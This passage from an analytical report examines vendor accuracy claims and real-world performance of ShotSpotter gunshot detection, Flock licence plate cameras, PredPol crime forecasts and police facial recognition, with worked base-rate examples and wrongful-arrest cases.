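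Estimates of unreported gunfire can have a similar weakness. Edgeworth's audit opens with a Brookings Institution figure that 88% of gunfire goes unreported. That figure is based on ShotSpotter's data on gunfire, so any false alerts would have made the unreported share look larger.

Some evidence from outside New York suggests that many alerts are false. The ACLU of Massachusetts linked 16% of Boston's alerts to fireworks, backfiring vehicles and other common city sounds. If that is right, precision there was at most 84%.

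A city might also accept low accuracy, and the many wasted trips it causes, to find one wounded person. But a study of 68 large metropolitan counties, which Chicago's inspector general cited, found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. A few lives saved in each county might not show up in those totals.

### Why cities keep it

New York's police could see from their own tracking data, without the comptroller's findings, how rarely they confirmed an alert. Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), which represents people accused of crimes, obtained that data through a records request and published an analysis in late 2024. Between March 2015 and August 2024, police confirmed 16.57% of 75,266 alerts and recovered a gun after fewer than 0.9%. During those years the department expanded coverage from about 15 square miles to 90, and the 2021 renewal added $22 million to the contract.

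This suggests that belief in the advertised accuracy was not the only reason for renewing. The department told the auditors that ShotSpotter brought officers to victims faster, gave them a more precise location and made their work safer, and that the mere presence of officers responding to alerts discouraged crime. However, the tracking data do not rule out that the company's claims had an effect. A police chief who believed the 97% could read a low confirmation rate as proof that gunfire leaves little evidence. Minutes or emails from the renewals might show which view prevailed.

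The claimed speed advantage also depended on which 911 calls were used for comparison. Public data implied that police reached ShotSpotter alerts five minutes sooner than emergencies reported to 911, but the 911 figure included robberies, burglaries and other serious incidents. When the auditors compared the alerts only with 911 reports of outdoor gunfire in June 2023, the advantage was 1 minute 38 seconds. Police replied that the true advantage was larger because people hesitate before they call, a delay that neither side could measure.

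In 2018 Chicago signed a three-year ShotSpotter contract by adopting the terms of Louisville's, without holding its own competition. The city has gone more than two years without the system, but in November 2026 its voters backed a return to gunshot detection (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). In one poll, most respondents also worried about false reports wasting officers' time (WTTW News, 2026, *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System*). On 18 November the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

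Other cities have kept the technology. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). Buchanan reported on 3 December that Phoenix had renewed a $6 million gunshot detection contract despite limited data on its effectiveness (*Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, 2026).

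### Flock's cameras in Roseville

Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing cars, read their licence plates and alert police when a plate matches a list of wanted vehicles. An officer can compare the photograph with the software's reading, so a police department can count misreads instead of estimating limits on their number.

Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 about vehicles listed as stolen or linked to a felony. Flock's software had misread the plate in 71% of them, or about 1,010. Business Insider obtained the records and published the finding in July 2026, according to *Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time* (Dellinger, 2026). That headline and others like it are misleading because the 71% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras read.

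As with the benefits fraud detector, a camera can read most plates correctly and still produce mostly false alerts, because wanted cars are rare. Suppose a million cars pass, 100 of them are wanted, and the camera reads 96% of plates correctly. If one in 170 misreadings happens to match a wanted car's plate, the camera will produce about 96 correct alerts and about 235 false ones.

| | Cars | Misread plates | Alerts |
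|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| Not wanted | 999,900 | 39,996 | 235 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 331 |

In this example, 235 of the 331 alerts (71%) are false, even though the camera wrongly flags only about one innocent car in 4,250. The numbers are invented to match Roseville's result, but real systems can also produce mostly false alerts while wrongly flagging only a small share of innocent cars.

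Flock told Dellinger that the 71% was a "mischaracterization" of its accuracy. It said that under optimal conditions its cameras capture more than 99% of plates and read the text with more than 96% accuracy. The meaning of the 96% depends on whether Flock counts whole plates or individual characters. Red Banyan, a public relations firm, takes it to mean individual characters in its analysis *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?* If so, and if errors are independent, the camera would read all seven characters of a plate correctly only about 75% of the time (0.96⁷), and the share of false alerts in the example above would rise to about 95%.

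The company also said Roseville's installation was unusual. The city used older hardware, mounted the cameras higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends, and photographed only the backs of cars to avoid recording faces. These differences could well explain many of the misreadings. But Roseville can learn little about its own cameras from a test under optimal conditions. Flock says the cameras' performance has since improved significantly, which Roseville's police dispute. In April 2025, according to Red Banyan, a supervisor told the company that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong.

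Police in Roseville, California, learned to work around errors in Flock's license plate cameras. The cameras misread one innocent driver's plate at least six times, taking a 9 for an 8, and a supervisor joked about having memorised it, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). The department complained to Flock dozens of times over four years. Officers treated the alerts as leads and had to verify every plate before acting, and the department says no misreading led to a stop or an arrest. Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* (2026) reports that Roseville still uses the cameras and credits them with solving crimes.

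California does not require that check, and officers elsewhere have not always made it. Dellinger cites at least 27 cases collected by the Institute for Justice, a legal advocacy group, in which police wrongly stopped, detained or arrested drivers after a plate reader alert. In Arkansas this year, officers held a family at gunpoint after a misreading.

A licence plate reader can read a plate correctly and still lead police to stop an innocent person if the list of wanted cars is wrong. An audit found that Los Angeles police, who have since let their Flock contract expire, had stopped 161 innocent people in two months because of licence plate alerts. Better plate reading would not have prevented most of those stops, because the main problem was outdated or inaccurate entries in the list.

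## Did predictive policing software do what it was sold to do?

A crime forecast is harder to check than a licence plate alert, which an officer can check by looking at the car. A patrol that arrives in time may prevent the crime and make a good forecast look wrong. PredPol, a Californian company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold crime forecasts to police departments for about a decade. In trials run by its founders and their colleagues, the software picked riskier places than police analysts did, but the trials did not show that it prevented more crime than an analyst's map. Nearly all the predictions that outsiders later checked matched no reported crime.

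### How PredPol chose where to send patrols

PredPol's software used only the type, place and time of past crimes. A police department set up an automatic feed of its crime reports and chose which crimes to predict. For each shift, it received a map marked with 500-by-500-foot boxes, and the company advised officers to "get in the box" when they had free time. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, described this process in 2021, after it and Gizmodo used data from an unsecured server to analyse 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies.

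The model comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary can likewise make another crime on the same block more likely. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the rate at which the model expects crime in box *n* at time *t*:

rate = *μ*ₙ + the sum, over earlier crimes in the box, of *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

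Here *μ*ₙ is the box's background rate, which the software estimated from the previous 365 days. Each earlier crime, at time *t*ᵢ, adds a temporary increase. The average number of further crimes that one crime triggers is *θ*, and *ω* sets how fast the effect fades. Every morning at four, the software re-estimated these values, ranked the boxes, and put the top 20 on the map.

Suppose a block has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.1 per day. A burglary would triple the rate to 0.03, and a week later it would have fallen to about 0.02. So even on the day after a burglary, the chance of another crime on that block would be only about 3%.

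In practice, the software's boxes changed little from day to day. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, 97% of one day's boxes reappeared the next day, and 62% were on the map a month later. Most of the time, the software directed officers to places with a long record of crime.

### How one customer's praise became the next customer's evidence

PredPol's Donnie Fowler emailed San Francisco's police in 2012 and 2013 to sell them the software. In his email signature, he claimed its predictions were "twice as accurate as those made by vet cops". Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* quotes the emails from an SF Weekly investigation. On its website, under the heading "Proven Results", the company said it had predicted twice as much crime as experienced crime analysts in six-month randomised trials. The website's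 claim was closer to the truth because the trials compared the software with analysts, not veteran officers.

The same web page advertised a 13% fall in crime in Foothill, another Los Angeles division. That was about one fewer crime a day than the year before, and crime can change that much without any new software. In Santa Cruz, where PredPol ran its pilot, recorded crime rose by 20% in the software's second year and then fell sharply, so the fall alone doesn't show that the software worked.

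Alhambra, a small city near Los Angeles, bought the software in 2012 for $27,500. The contract required the city to "provide testimonials, as requested by PredPol", to introduce the company to other agencies and to host visitors from those agencies. The city also had to take part in marketing, including press conferences, trade shows and speaking engagements.

PredPol had already used Los Angeles to promote its software in a similar way. It sent news articles about the city's apparent success to dozens of other departments. Its sales literature gave contact details for Sean Malinowski of the Los Angeles police, who was also an author of the trials. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of the company, prepared a confidential briefing for officials in Columbia, South Carolina, with graphs of the Los Angeles results. According to Techdirt, the same claims persuaded Alhambra to buy the software,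 and Alhambra then had to recommend it to others. But Los Angeles police told SF Weekly that they had no contract with PredPol, and in 2019 they were still getting the software free, so other cities could not tell from their example whether it was worth the price.

A customer's praise can also be hard to confirm. A police sergeant in Plainfield, New Jersey, gave the company a quotation for its website about a robbery ten feet from a spot the software had predicted, and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted areas. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* reports that a captain in the same department did not recognise the incident, and that officials there said they had never used the software to direct patrols. The sergeant had retired, and reporters could not reach him.

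The company also chose which research its customers saw. In 2018 its founders calculated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods up to 400% more than white residents. They found an adjustment that spread the predictions more evenly but made them less accurate. PredPol did not send customers this paper, and its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said it was an academic study done independently of the company. But PredPol had included the Los Angeles trials in its sales material, and those were also an academic study by some of the same people. MacDonald also defended leaving the algorithm unchanged, saying the adjustment would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

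### What the Los Angeles and Kent trials measured

Mohler and colleagues ran their trials between 2011 and 2013 and published the results in 2015. Each day the algorithm and a police analyst separately chose the same number of boxes, usually 20 for a 12-hour shift. To measure accuracy, the researchers counted the crimes in boxes that officers had not been told to patrol.

| Division | Share of crimes in algorithm's boxes | Share of crimes in analyst's boxes | Ratio |
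|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 1.4 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.2 |

These shares measure sensitivity, and they are much better than chance, since randomly placed boxes would have caught about 0.1% of crimes in Kent and 1% in Los Angeles. But the analysts were a fairly weak comparison, because their boxes did no better, statistically, than a simple map of the previous week's crimes. The algorithm caught about 1.6 to 2 times as much crime as that map. A map of the whole previous year might have come closer, because the algorithm's boxes moved so little, but the trials did not include one. However, Mohler and colleagues cite tests on old data in which statistical models beat conventional maps.

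The researchers also tried to measure the effect on crime. On 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, a random draw decided whether officers received the algorithm's map or the analyst's, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. With the algorithm's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, that meant 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, a 7.4% reduction from the 58 the researchers would expect with no patrol in the boxes. The estimate for the analyst's map was about half as large and not statistically significant.

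The two estimates do not establish that the algorithm's map prevented more crime than the analyst's. They differ by 0.00051 crimes per minute of patrol, which is less than the standard error of the difference, about 0.00067 if the estimates are independent. In the Foothill division, officers followed each kind of map on 62 days. The division recorded 346 crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's.

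The 7.4% figure could also be too high, because officers' maps were assigned at random but the time they spent in the boxes was not. Officers went to the boxes when they had time, and they have more time on days with little crime. This could account for some of the link between patrol and lower crime.

The paper discloses that five of its seven authors had ties to PredPol. George Mohler and Brantingham co-founded the company, and three others sat on its advisory board. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trials. The random draw limited how far anyone's hopes could affect the results, but a buyer would still want the trials repeated by people with nothing to gain.

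A buyer who looked for an independent opinion might have found CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes. It rates the algorithm "Promising" based on this one trial. It also describes the 7.4% as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols, a stronger result than the one in the paper.

### What Shreveport and Los Angeles found

The police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own forecasting model, so their trial tested the general idea rather than PredPol's product. In 2012, three districts sent overtime patrols to blocks where the model expected property crime. Three similar districts sent theirs to places where such crimes had recently clustered. RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the trial in 2014 and found no statistically significant difference in crime between the two groups.

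The trial covered only six districts, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The districts using the forecasts also cut their effort by more than 60% over the trial and did not agree on what officers should do in the marked blocks. In two of them, property crime fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts during the first four months, when patrols were most intense, but we cannot tell whether the forecasts, the tactics or the extra hours caused the drop. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018) also raises the simpler possibility that forecasts add too little to what police can already see on an ordinary map of recent crime.

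Los Angeles had used PredPol since 2011, and its results there had helped to sell the product elsewhere. In the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the city's inspector general could not determine whether the software reduced crime. Two systems recorded how long officers spent in the boxes where PredPol predicted crime, and their totals differed greatly. For one year in the Harbor area, one system showed 9 hours and the other 373. He recommended that the department look for independent evaluations of its programmes.

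### How the software could be twice as good and still almost always wrong

Neither evaluation counted how often PredPol correctly predicted a crime in one of its boxes. A fair count has to exclude the boxes that police visited, because a visit might have prevented a crime. Of the 38 agencies in The Markup's investigation, only Plainfield supplied enough data on its officers' locations to exclude those boxes.

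PredPol gave Plainfield 23,760 predictions between late February and mid-December 2018. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains how reporters removed the 129 that coincided with a police visit and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports. They counted a prediction as correct if the predicted type of crime took place during the shift and inside the predicted area, which they enlarged slightly to be generous. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under 0.5%, were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault (32 of 5,722) and 0.1% for burglary.

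PredPol's claim of "twice as accurate" compares the software with a person, while the Plainfield figure measures the software's precision, so the figure does not by itself refute the claim. The Los Angeles field trials contain enough information to calculate both measures for the days when officers carried the maps.

| | Boxes | Crimes inside boxes | Crimes per 100 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | about 8,700 | 81 | 0.9 |
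| Analyst | about 9,200 | 44 | 0.5 |

The algorithm did about twice as well as the analysts, though about 99% of its boxes had no crime in them. Patrols may have prevented a few crimes, but in Southwest there was still only about 1 crime per 100 boxes on days when officers did not have the algorithm's map.

Precision was bound to be low because the software marked so many boxes for so few crimes. Plainfield received 80 predictions a day but had only 336 reported crimes of the kinds PredPol was predicting, or about 1.1 a day. Even if each crime had fallen in a different predicted box, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct. Plainfield's result looks respectable on the measure PredPol's founders preferred, which was the share of crimes predicted. The predictions matched 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, about the same share as in Maidstone, although the two tests used different boxes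 and crime types.

The length of the forecast period also matters. A red block on Shreveport's maps had at least a 60% chance of a property crime over a whole month, while a PredPol box covered a single shift. A seller could therefore make a forecast look far more precise by lengthening the period, without helping an officer decide where to be that night.

As with a fraud flag, a 1% chance can justify a quick check, such as driving past, but not treating anyone in the box as a suspect. Doubling a very small chance still leaves it very small, so the claim "twice as accurate" doesn't help a police chief tell which use is justified.

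The Plainfield test was limited to one city of about 54,000 people, and PredPol had told another customer that its software might not be very effective where there was little crime. The reporters could match predictions only with reported crimes, so some of the "wrong" boxes may have contained crimes that nobody reported. A federal survey found that only 41% of victims of violent crime went to the police. But even if only two in five crimes were reported, correcting for that would raise precision from under 0.5% to only about 1%. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it did not have a Plainfield analyst pick boxes for comparison, so the test doesn't show whether PredPol beat the department's own staff. Geolitica did not respond to the findings.

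### Did officers trust the predictions too much?

Police seem to have mostly ignored the software's predictions. Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of the software, and Captain David Guarino told The Markup, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all." He said the department had bought it to reduce crime more effectively, and that the money might have been better spent on a mentoring programme for young people.

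Officers in Elgin, Illinois, routinely questioned the predictions, according to a 2019 thesis by the police chief, Ana Lalley. Many thought they could make similar predictions from experience, which is plausible for software whose boxes stay in the same places for weeks. When Elgin raised these doubts, the company replied with the warning about places with little crime. The warning was useful, but it came after Elgin had bought the product.

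Police in Los Angeles also seem to have relied little on the software. In January 2019 police vehicles made 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes, and 74% lasted less than a minute. Many were probably cars on their way somewhere else. Officers could follow the maps, since they had logged stops averaging 20 minutes during the trials, but that average excluded cars that only drove through.

Other departments were happier with PredPol. Police in Decatur, Georgia, said that the program, combined with their officers' own knowledge, helped them use patrols more efficiently. When The Markup asked the other 37 agencies whether a prediction had led directly to an arrest, none could name one. That makes it hard to show that overtrust in PredPol harmed a particular person, but it does not rule out harm. The predictions were concentrated in poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods, often where arrest rates were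 already high. Commanders could have used the predictions to justify patrols they would have ordered anyway.

PredPol's claims therefore explain purchases better than they explain what officers did, but they only partly explain the purchases. Slides published by the National Academies list budget cuts, political pressure and the appeal of seeming objective among the reasons police adopted such technology. In Jennings, Missouri, which used a rival product called HunchLab, commanders believed that data would help officers police more objectively, according to The Marshall Project's *Policing the Future* (2016). PredPol encouraged the same hope by saying that leaving race out of its data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other systems. But because crime reports are biased, leaving race out of the data does not remove its influence.

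### Lists of people

Officers have more reason to act on a forecast when it names a person. Chicago's police used a list of people whom a model rated as likely to be involved in a shooting. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood found that people on the list were more likely than a comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, and suggested that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. If so, the officers were using a forecast about future shootings to identify who had committed past ones, a use for which it had not been shown to work.

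A seller's advertising probably did not cause that reliance. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology developed Chicago's model with the police. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, drew up its own list of likely offenders, and deputies went repeatedly to their homes.

Los Angeles police designed a similar list with a research firm, Justice & Security Strategies, and used Palantir software to produce bulletins about the people on it. Analysts gave a person five points for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation and more for a record of violence or guns. Each bulletin carried a warning that it did not by itself justify stopping or arresting anyone. The inspector general found that divisions chose people inconsistently and that most of those listed had few or no recorded contacts with police. These programmes show that agencies can put too much weight on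 predictions they helped to create, although the wider enthusiasm that vendors promoted may have contributed to a department's confidence in its own work.

### New York asks for a test first

Black's *Predictive Policing Is Here Now* reports that New York's police commissioner, William Bratton, was already committed to forecasting in May 2015. The department still wanted vendors to prove themselves on its own data before it paid any of them. The NYPD's draft *Predictive Analytics Test Project Gift Agreement*, from April 2015, set out a free 30-day trial. The department would give PredPol seven years of crime records, update them daily and receive new predictions each day, without promising anything in return.

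In September the department invited PredPol to join a wider evaluation lasting 30 to 90 days, again free and with no guarantee of a contract. PredPol accepted in October (NYPD (2015) includes both letters). This was a much better basis for a purchase than a testimonial from another city, because the test would use New York's own crimes and could show which product forecast them best. Finding out whether the forecasts reduced crime would have required a field trial like the one in Los Angeles.

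New York's terms were almost the reverse of Alhambra's. The draft agreement barred PredPol from using the predictions or reports for any other purpose, so it could not have advertised a good result. The later terms made the project's existence confidential, which would also have kept a bad result from other buyers, including smaller cities without New York's bargaining power. The letters and the draft, which predate any scores, record how the department planned the test.

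### From prediction to patrol management

Santa Cruz banned predictive policing in June 2020, and Los Angeles also stopped using PredPol. By 2022 the company was emphasizing prediction less. It offered police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated daily patrol guidance. San Ramon chose the cheapest, which, like the middle level, let a department map where its officers had been and choose its own places to patrol.

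Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to ResourceRouter, SoundThinking's own patrol product. SoundThinking had bought HunchLab in 2018, but said it had not acquired any of Geolitica's crime prediction code. The trials in Los Angeles and Kent therefore provide no evidence that ResourceRouter works.

SoundThinking promoted the combined product as a "best-in-class deployment system" that would help departments make the most of limited staff. This claim is harder to check than PredPol's. Reporters could compare PredPol's boxes with crime reports, but no comparable list can show whether a department has deployed its officers well. To test this, a buyer would have to agree with the seller beforehand on what should improve, such as response times or burglaries, and then compare districts that use the software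 with similar districts that do not.

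## Did accuracy claims lead police to trust facial recognition matches too much?

A face search gives police the name of a possible suspect, so officers who trust it too much may arrest an innocent person. Vendors have made strong accuracy claims to police, and officers have arrested people on little more than a match, but there is much less evidence that the claims led to the arrests.

### How a face search works

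A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored face. Police who want to identify a stranger need a one-to-many search, which compares one face with every face in a database.

The search starts with a probe image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for each photograph in the database, and gives each photograph a similarity score. It ranks the photographs by score and lists the highest as candidates. A detective or analyst then decides whether any of them could be the person in the probe image.

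The threshold is the lowest score a photograph needs to appear on the candidate list. A high threshold keeps most innocent people off the list, but it also makes the software miss more of the people police are looking for. Without a threshold, every search returns a full list of candidates, even if the suspect is not in the database. Techdirt's *How AI Can Lead To False Arrests & Wrongful Convictions* (2026) points out that people who design medical diagnostic tests openly weigh the harm of each kind of error before they set a threshold.

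A similarity score of 93% does not mean that there is a 93% chance that two photographs show the same person. That chance also depends on how large the database is and whether it contains the suspect. Suppose it does not, and the software has a one-in-ten-million chance of scoring any given innocent person above the threshold. If *f* is that chance, *N* is the number of people in the database and the comparisons are independent, then:

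chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

| People in the database | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1.6 million | 0.16 | 15% |
| 12 million | 1.2 | 70% |
| 3 billion | 300 | almost 100% |

An agency can raise the threshold as its database grows, but the system will then miss more true matches. A larger database also makes the human check harder, because the closest of 12 million strangers will usually look more like the suspect than the closest of 100,000.

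Police often then show a witness the candidate's photograph in a line-up with photographs of other people. Because the software chose the candidate for resembling the suspect, a witness who remembers the suspect's face well may pick an innocent lookalike. That choice can look like separate evidence, though it depends on the same resemblance.

For example, suppose a match has a 50% chance of being right, and witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time. If they would pick an ordinary innocent person 10% of the time, a positive identification raises the chance that police have the right person to 86%. If they would pick a close lookalike 50% of the time, it raises the chance only to 55%. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, called a witness identification based solely on a search result "inherently suggestive" in a brief supporting Porcha Woodruff, who sued over her arrest in Detroit.

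### What NIST's tests measure

NIST independently tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit, using its own photographs. It measures two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the database that return somebody above the threshold.

The face search company Clearview AI submitted an algorithm to NIST in June 2024. NIST tested it on a database of 1.6 million people, both with no minimum similarity score and with one strict enough that only 0.3% of searches for people not in the database returned a match.

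| Probe image | Right person not ranked first (no threshold) | Right person missed (strict threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Mug shot from the front | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Border-crossing photograph | 0.12% | 0.64% |
| Webcam photograph | 0.74% | 1.70% |
| Mug shot in profile | 4.42% | 12.87% |
| Immigration kiosk photograph | 4.91% | 6.61% |

The type of photograph affected accuracy far more than the choice between good products. Clearview's algorithm missed over 50 times as many people in profile photographs as in frontal ones. The most accurate algorithm in the comparison did only slightly better on profiles, failing to rank the right person first in 3.9% of searches.

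Even with frontal mug shots, a miss rate of 0.08% covers only people who are in the database, so it does not mean that the top candidate is right 99.92% of the time. If police search without a threshold and half of their suspects are not in the database, about half of the top candidates will be innocent. As with the benefits fraud detector, precision depends on a base rate, which here is how often the database contains the suspect.

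Leading products are still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a face recognition vendor, announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's latest identification tests, including the largest, a search of 12 million people's mug shots. It also said that its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. But an algorithm can rank higher on a test where it makes more errors. When NIST used no threshold, Clearview's algorithm ranked higher on profile photographs (20th) than on frontal ones (66th), although it missed far more people in profile.

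None of the images in the table came from a security camera. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came from "mostly excellent cooperative" mug shots, taken with an attendant present. A 2018 edition included faces cropped from surveillance-style footage, but only 90,000, compared with 26.6 million portraits.

In a poor video frame, the face may be small, dark or turned away. The software then has less detail to distinguish the suspect from other people, and a stranger's photograph may score higher than the suspect's. A police department can use NIST's results to choose a good algorithm, but to learn how often its searches will go wrong, it has to test the product on images from its own cases, including images of people who are not in the database.

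The risk of a false match also differs between groups. A 2019 NIST study of 189 algorithms found that Black and Asian people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, as Lazzaro (2025) reports in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*. The 100-fold difference is the maximum, and algorithms differed widely. Mug shot databases can add to the disparity. If police arrest Black people more often for minor offences, the databases will hold more photographs of Black people for the software to match.

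### What Clearview told police

Clearview AI built its database by copying billions of photographs from social media and other websites. Around 2019 it gave police the *Clearview FAQ*, which advertised a "98.6% accuracy rate" and promised that "you will almost never get a false positive". According to the FAQ, a search would produce either a correct match or no result, and a photograph should work even in bad lighting.

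Other answers in the same document contradicted this. According to one, the software labelled its results "possible" or "similar", so it evidently did return people who might not be the suspect. Another called results "indicative and not definitive" and said officers "MUST conduct further research". Clearview also refused to guarantee accuracy, as FaceFirst had in its San Diego contract.

The company also warned in a memo that low light, bad angles, low resolution, hats and glasses all made a correct match less likely, and wrote that users "should exercise additional scrutiny" with such images. POGO's *Face Recognition Is Far from the Sci-Fi Super-Tool Its Sellers Claim*, an analysis by a government watchdog, discusses the memo alongside the FAQ. An officer who remembered only the promise about false positives might still have seen little reason to check a match.

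Some of the FAQ's advice could also have increased the risk. If a search found nothing, the FAQ suggested trying the photograph again in a week or two, because Clearview was adding millions of pictures a day. A repeat search can help if the suspect's picture has since been added, but if it hasn't, the larger database gives more innocent lookalikes a chance to appear.

Clearview had little public evidence for its claims at the time. Its marketing cited a 98% score on MegaFace, a University of Washington benchmark, but BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that the university had never verified the result. The company also told officers that its software was "100% accurate across all demographic groups". US regulators later took action against another vendor, IntelliVision, over a similar claim.

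Clearview supported its accuracy claims with a test modelled on one by the ACLU. In 2018 the ACLU had used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software had wrongly matched 28 members. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told BuzzFeed News that the company had applied the ACLU's "test and methodology" because it appreciated the group's work on bias. But Clearview searched for politicians in its own database, which it said contained their pictures. The ACLU's *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign* objected that this left open how often police would get a false match for someone whose photograph wasn't there. The objection is sound, because a search for people known to be in the database mainly tests how often the software fails to find them.

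### What officers learned from free trials

Clearview offered officers 30 days of unlimited free searches. Until March 2020, they could sign up without a superior's approval, and the company urged them to "run wild" and try the app on friends and family. BuzzFeed News obtained data showing that people at 1,803 public agencies had run almost 340,000 searches by February 2020. Officials at 34 public bodies told BuzzFeed News they had found staff using the app without approval.

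The trials also let officers test Clearview's claims, and many were unimpressed. An employee in Eugene, Oregon, tried the software on colleagues who had agreed to take part and found it "very inaccurate", according to statements that POGO collected from the BuzzFeed investigation. A detective in Aberdeen, North Carolina, said it worked with good pictures taken directly from Facebook but gave inconclusive results with anything worse. She estimated that 90% of the department's surveillance video was not good enough. Police in Texarkana, Texas, stopped using the software after a few months because of concerns about reliability and privacy.

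In Forest Park, Illinois, Clearview's software correctly identified a Black woman suspected of stealing an engagement ring. It also matched her picture to three other Black people who had nothing to do with the theft, an error that, according to the FAQ, would almost never happen. In a separate test for BuzzFeed News, someone with access to the app ran more than 30 searches, some with computer-generated faces. For two of those faces, both depicting people of colour, the software returned photographs of real people.

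Other users, including immigration officials and police in Raleigh, North Carolina, were satisfied. They said they had used the software in child exploitation cases, where a suspect's photograph from the internet may be much clearer than a frame from a shop camera. Ton-That said independent tests and the absence of reported wrongful arrests showed that the software worked without bias. The company did not supply the tests, but BuzzFeed News also found no wrongful arrests at that time.

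The trials probably taught officers more about misses than about false matches. An officer who uploads his own picture knows what the answer should be, but when he searches for a stranger, he can't tell that a convincing lookalike is the wrong person. Police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, paid for the software but rarely got a match. That kind of experience could make officers use the product less without making them doubt the matches it did produce.

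When POGO criticised Clearview in 2021, it noted that the company generally avoided independent tests. Clearview no longer does, and NIST found its 2024 algorithm very accurate on good photographs. Those results are not evidence for Clearview's claims about its 2019 software. NIST also used a database of 1.6 million people, while Clearview already claimed to have more than 3 billion pictures in 2021. A larger database is more likely to contain an innocent lookalike.

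### Arrests after a match

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. The total may be much higher, since most police departments don't have to report when they use the technology. Nobody has a full count of the correct arrests that began with a face search, so these cases cannot show how often a match leads police to the wrong person.

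Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had not committed. According to his lawsuit, ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the image used for the facial recognition search was grainy and badly lit, and the man in it was not looking at the camera. The search returned Williams as a possible match. Police then showed a photo line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft, and she chose Williams. Her choice added little evidence, because she was comparing his photograph with the same footage the software had used.

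Detroit settled in June 2024 and paid Williams $300,000. The city agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a line-up that directly followed one. It also promised to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit past cases in which police had used a face search to get an arrest warrant. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided what the detective had believed.

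Detroit's police leaders did not publicly claim that the software was reliable on its own. The complaint quotes James Craig, then the police chief, as saying that "96 percent of the time it would misidentify" if police used nothing else. But he said this in June 2020, after the arrest had become national news, so the remark does not show what anyone had told the detective before the arrest.

Police arrested Robert Dillon in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home. His lawsuit alleges that a facial recognition search using poor surveillance images had produced "a 93% match" with him, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the case weeks after the arrest.

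If the officer saw the figure of 93%, it may have misled him more than any advertisement, because a similarity score looks like the probability of guilt. But ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that he also had the results of a licence plate search, which indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the incident. It says that he left this out of his warrant application, along with the poor quality of the image and the physical differences between Dillon and the suspect. If so, trust in computers does not fully explain his actions, because he left out one system's result while relying on another's. He may have settled on a suspect and stopped looking for reasons to doubt that choice.

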